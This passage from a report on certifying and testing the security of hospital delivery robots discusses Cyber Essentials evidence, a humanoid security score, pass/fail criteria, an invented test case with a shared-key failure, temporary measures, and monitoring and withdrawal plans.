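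A certificate can also go out of date. *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025) describes it as unresolved whether a certificate should cover a sensor, a whole device, or a device running one particular software version. If a robot receives six updates a year, only a certificate for one version shows the hospital exactly what the assessor tested. The hospital should record the software version and settings at every test. Memmesheimer and colleagues did not record exact software versions and acknowledge that nobody can now reproduce their tests exactly.

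### Whether certification reduces attacks

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of attacks on certified and uncertified robots. If KUKA is right that its certificate was the first of its kind, researchers have had less than five months to collect such data.

The nearest evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that certifies organisations against five basic security controls. *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a government speech, says that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), published by the British technology ministry, DSIT, cites a reduction of 80%, based on claims in 2022 by organisations with the same insurance policy. Neither figure proves that certification caused the difference, because, as DSIT acknowledges, organisations that seek it may already be more careful.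 Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure of attacks, and results from office networks may not apply to robots.

About 59% of the published flaws in products certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying IT products, became public after certification. Products that passed stricter assessments tended to have less severe flaws, but hardly fewer. A hospital should therefore expect fewer basic mistakes in a certified product, but still prepare for flaws that the assessor missed.

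### A security score for humanoid robots

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) tried to express a robot's security as a single number. In *SoK*, they scored three humanoids using 39 attacks and 35 defences collected from 89 studies. Digit, a warehouse robot, scored 79.5%. Unitree's G1 EDU scored 48.9% and Pepper, which talks to visitors in shops and libraries, scored 39.9%.

They give each attack a weight by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that cannot apply to a robot gets a weight of zero. For each defence, they estimate how well it works against the attack and how fully the maker has implemented it. A defence that is 50% effective and half implemented provides 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% coverage. They combine the coverage c of all the defences against one attack with the formula

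total coverage = 1 − (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − c₃₅)

The robot's score is the average coverage of all the attacks, with heavier attacks counting for more.

The formula assumes that defences fail independently. Two defences with 50% coverage each combine to give 75%, but if both rely on the same key, a thief with that key may defeat both. The formula also gives too much credit to large numbers of weak defences. A defence with the lowest rating above zero, 25%, for both effectiveness and implementation has about 6% coverage, yet ten such defences together would have 48% coverage against an attack.

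Surve and colleagues recalculated the scores 1,000 times, randomly changing the inputs by up to 25%, and got 79.5 ± 3.2, 48.9 ± 4.1 and 39.9 ± 2.8. Moderate errors in single estimates would therefore not change the robots' ranking. But independent random errors in hundreds of inputs largely cancel out, unlike a mistake that affects many inputs in the same direction, such as trusting inaccurate documents. The simulation also kept the assumption of independence, and it could not show that robots with higher scores are harder to break into.

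Surve and colleagues scored the three robots from public datasheets, official documentation and a standard scenario of use, without attacking them, so a weakness that a maker never documented could not lower its robot's score. They warn that a robot with fewer features may score higher because it has fewer parts to attack, and they do not offer the scores as a definitive ranking. Because a total can hide serious weaknesses, they also calculate separate scores for seven layers of each robot, from the hardware to its conversations with people.

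A robot can have a high average score even if nothing prevents the worst attack. Suppose a robot has no defence against one attack with the maximum weight of 1, and 90% coverage against each of the other 38 attacks, which have a weight of 0.3 each. Its score is (38 × 0.3 × 0.9) / (38 × 0.3 + 1), or 83%, which is higher than Digit's.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* concludes that the main weakness of many four-legged robots is a failure to apply established safeguards rather than a lack of new ones. One of its examples is the Vision 60's control channel, which had no authentication.

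### When to use a score and when to use pass or fail

A score is suitable when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. In the library trial that Memmesheimer and colleagues describe, book recommendations made up 60% of the robot's dialogue score and saying goodbye made up 10%. A robot that recommended books perfectly but never said goodbye could still score 90%, which seems fair. For safety tests such as the emergency stop, the team set a pass-or-fail criterion in advance, because good recommendations do not make up for failing to detect a person.

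Pass-or-fail tests have drawbacks too. If a robot must stop within 1.05 metres, one that needs 1.06 metres fails, although it is hardly more dangerous than one that just passes. A maker also gains nothing by doing better than the limit. Scores show such differences and help a maker decide what to improve next.

A hospital can first reject every robot that fails a minimum requirement, then use scores to choose among the rest. It should never reconsider a rejected robot because of a good score for best practices.

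### A decision for the example robot

Suppose the hospital wants to deploy 25 of the example robots and tests ten of the minimum requirements as follows. All the results are invented.

| Requirement | Test | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up closes after use | Staff try to connect a new phone | Robot refuses | Pass |
| Every robot has its own key | Testers compare two robots' keys and try one key on the other robot's channel | Keys are identical and the channel opens | **Fail** |
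| The cloud checks who owns a robot | One test customer requests another's robot | Cloud refuses | Pass |
| The robot rejects altered and repeated commands | Maker's test tool sends 200 | Robot rejects and logs all 200 | Pass |
| The robot installs only signed software | Maker supplies a harmless altered file | Robot refuses | Pass |
| No networked software can raise the speed limit | Testers with root access on the planning computer try | Limit holds | Pass |
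| The robot stops when commands stop | Staff cut the commands 60 times at full speed in an empty corridor | Longest stop 1.02 m; limit 1.05 m | Pass |
| The stop button works without a network | Staff press it with the Wi-Fi and planning computer off | Robot stops every time | Pass |
| Signs cannot grant permission | Testers put up false notices near the drawer and along the route | Drawer stays shut and destination stays the same | Pass |
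| The maker answers reports and states when support ends | Hospital sends a test report and reads the contract | Reply in two days; support until 2036 | Pass |

The decision is not to deploy the robot as planned, although it passes nine out of ten tests. Anyone who extracts the key from one of the maker's 200 robots could send orders to all of them through the cloud, and the robots could not distinguish those orders from genuine ones. The speed limit would still protect patients from the hardest collisions, but the intruder could watch the wards through the cameras or send 25 robots to block a corridor.

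Some of the passes are stronger evidence than others. A single comparison shows whether two keys are identical. The 60 successful stops are weaker evidence, because a robot that failed 4.9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 60. It would take about 300 successful stops to provide equally strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%. The measured stopping distances help, since a robot that always stops in 0.8 metres is more reassuring than one that often comes close to the limit. But the trials cannot show how the robot would respond to an attacker who chose the worst moment, so the hospital also needs the design review and the attempted break-in.

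### When a temporary measure is enough

The maker says that it can give every robot its own key within 90 days. The hospital could wait, or look for a way to use some of the robots in the meantime:

| Temporary measure | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network | Attacks from infected office computers | Orders from anyone who has the shared key, through the maker's cloud |
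| Top speed of 0.5 m/s | The hardest collisions (7.5 joules instead of 67.5) | Spying, blocked corridors, slow collisions |
| No patients or visitors nearby | Most injuries | Spying, misuse of doors, a collision with a cleaner |
| No cloud connection and no modem | Any remote use of the shared key | Attacks from nearby, which other safeguards have to stop |

Putting the robots on a separate network would let the hospital report that it had taken action, but it would hide the failure without fixing it. The robots would still be connected to the cloud, and a thief could still use the shared key through that connection. Slowing the robots down and keeping the corridor empty would reduce the harm from a takeover but would not make one more difficult.

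Disconnecting the cloud is different because the shared key opens only the cloud's channels, so a thief could not use the key once the connection is gone. A temporary measure is acceptable if it makes the missing safeguard unnecessary and the hospital can test that it works. If the robots had also accepted the key over Bluetooth, disconnecting the cloud would not have been enough.

The hospital could therefore keep 20 robots in storage and use the other five to carry linen instead of medicines in a basement service corridor. Staff would enter each destination on the robot's screen. The maker would remove the modems, and the hospital's firewall would block all other outside connections. Testers would then try the shared key again to confirm that no order reached the robots. The robots would also move more slowly and stay away from patients, as extra protection in case a technician reconnected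 something by mistake.

This arrangement needs an end date, or it may become permanent. If someone has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of extracting a given robot's key, the invented figure used earlier, a key shared by 200 robots has about a 5% chance of leaking within 90 days, and the chance grows the longer the arrangement lasts. The key may also have leaked already, so the cloud connection should be off even if the deadline is short. If the maker misses the deadline, the five robots should go back into storage too, unless the hospital makes a new decision and records its reasons.

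### Conditions for keeping the robot in service

Passing the tests shows that a robot was ready when it was tested. To keep it in service, the hospital needs logs of logins, rejected commands, and changes to settings and software versions. The robot should send copies to a hospital server, since an intruder with root access could delete the logs on the robot. Someone also has to read them. A few automatic alarms for events such as a burst of rejected commands or a new outside connection are more useful than a large set of unread logs.

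One named person should be responsible for the robots and have the authority to stop them without asking a manager. A deputy should cover nights and holidays. If stopping the robots requires a committee's approval, an intruder may control them until the committee meets.

The hospital should rehearse withdrawing the whole fleet before it needs to. In the exercise, staff stop the robots, disconnect the cloud, move the machines out of the corridors and take over urgent deliveries. If a porter takes four minutes to push one robot to a storeroom and return, five porters need 20 minutes to clear 25 robots. If that is too long during a fire, the hospital needs parking places closer to the routes, or fewer robots. The exercise may also show whether anyone on the night shift knows how to release the brakes.

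Certain events should lead to a new assessment, though rarely to a repeat of every test:

| Event | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| An update to network or login software | Repeats the scan and the tests of logins and commands |
| An update to movement software, or a heavier load | Repeats the stopping and detection tests |
| A new door, lift or ward | Checks permissions and runs a trial there |
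| A newly published flaw in the robot or one of its components | Checks whether its version is affected and limits use until a repair arrives |
| An unexplained movement or command | Stops the affected robots and investigates before restarting them |
| A new owner of the maker, or a new cloud provider | Reviews the contract and repeats the cloud tests |
| A year without any of these | Repeats the short site tests |

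The yearly check catches gradual changes, such as a shared login or a firewall rule someone relaxed for a visiting technician. Cyber Essentials Plus, the independently tested version of the British scheme, also requires renewal every year.

### Box-ticking and the burden on small makers

Fixed lists of requirements can encourage people to collect documents instead of fixing robots, depending on how the requirements are worded. A maker can meet "has a policy on keys" by writing a policy, but meeting "one robot's key does not open another robot's channel" requires building the robot properly.

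British experience suggests that a short list need not stop organisations from doing more. According to DSIT, 76% of the Cyber Essentials users it surveyed had taken precautions beyond the five controls. These answers are self-reported, and careful organisations may have been more likely to join. DSIT also surveyed 53 organisations with ISO 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that an organisation can pass a broad management assessment and still have basic gaps that a short list would catch.

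The burden on small makers is a stronger objection, because a fixed cost weighs more heavily on a company that sells 200 robots than on one that sells 200,000. The designers of Cyber Essentials faced the same problem when outsiders proposed many additional controls. According to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, they considered whether each would make a tangible difference against the attacks they had in mind, knowing that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive. They settled on five controls. Robot requirements should face the same test, and each should apply only where the danger exists, so a robot with no cloud connection should not need cloud testing.

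Sharing results would save more money than dropping tests. Suppose testing the model costs €40,000 and testing each installation costs €5,000. If eight hospitals each pay for both, the total is 8 × €45,000, or €360,000. If the maker pays for one independent test of the model and gives all eight hospitals the full report, the total is €40,000 + 8 × €5,000, or €80,000. Hospitals could also split the cost of the model test with a small maker, or a public body could pay for it.

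These arrangements can make the tests affordable, but small makers should still have to meet every minimum requirement. A 60 kg robot built by a company of ten people can still injure a patient in the corridor, and the patient has no way of knowing who built it.
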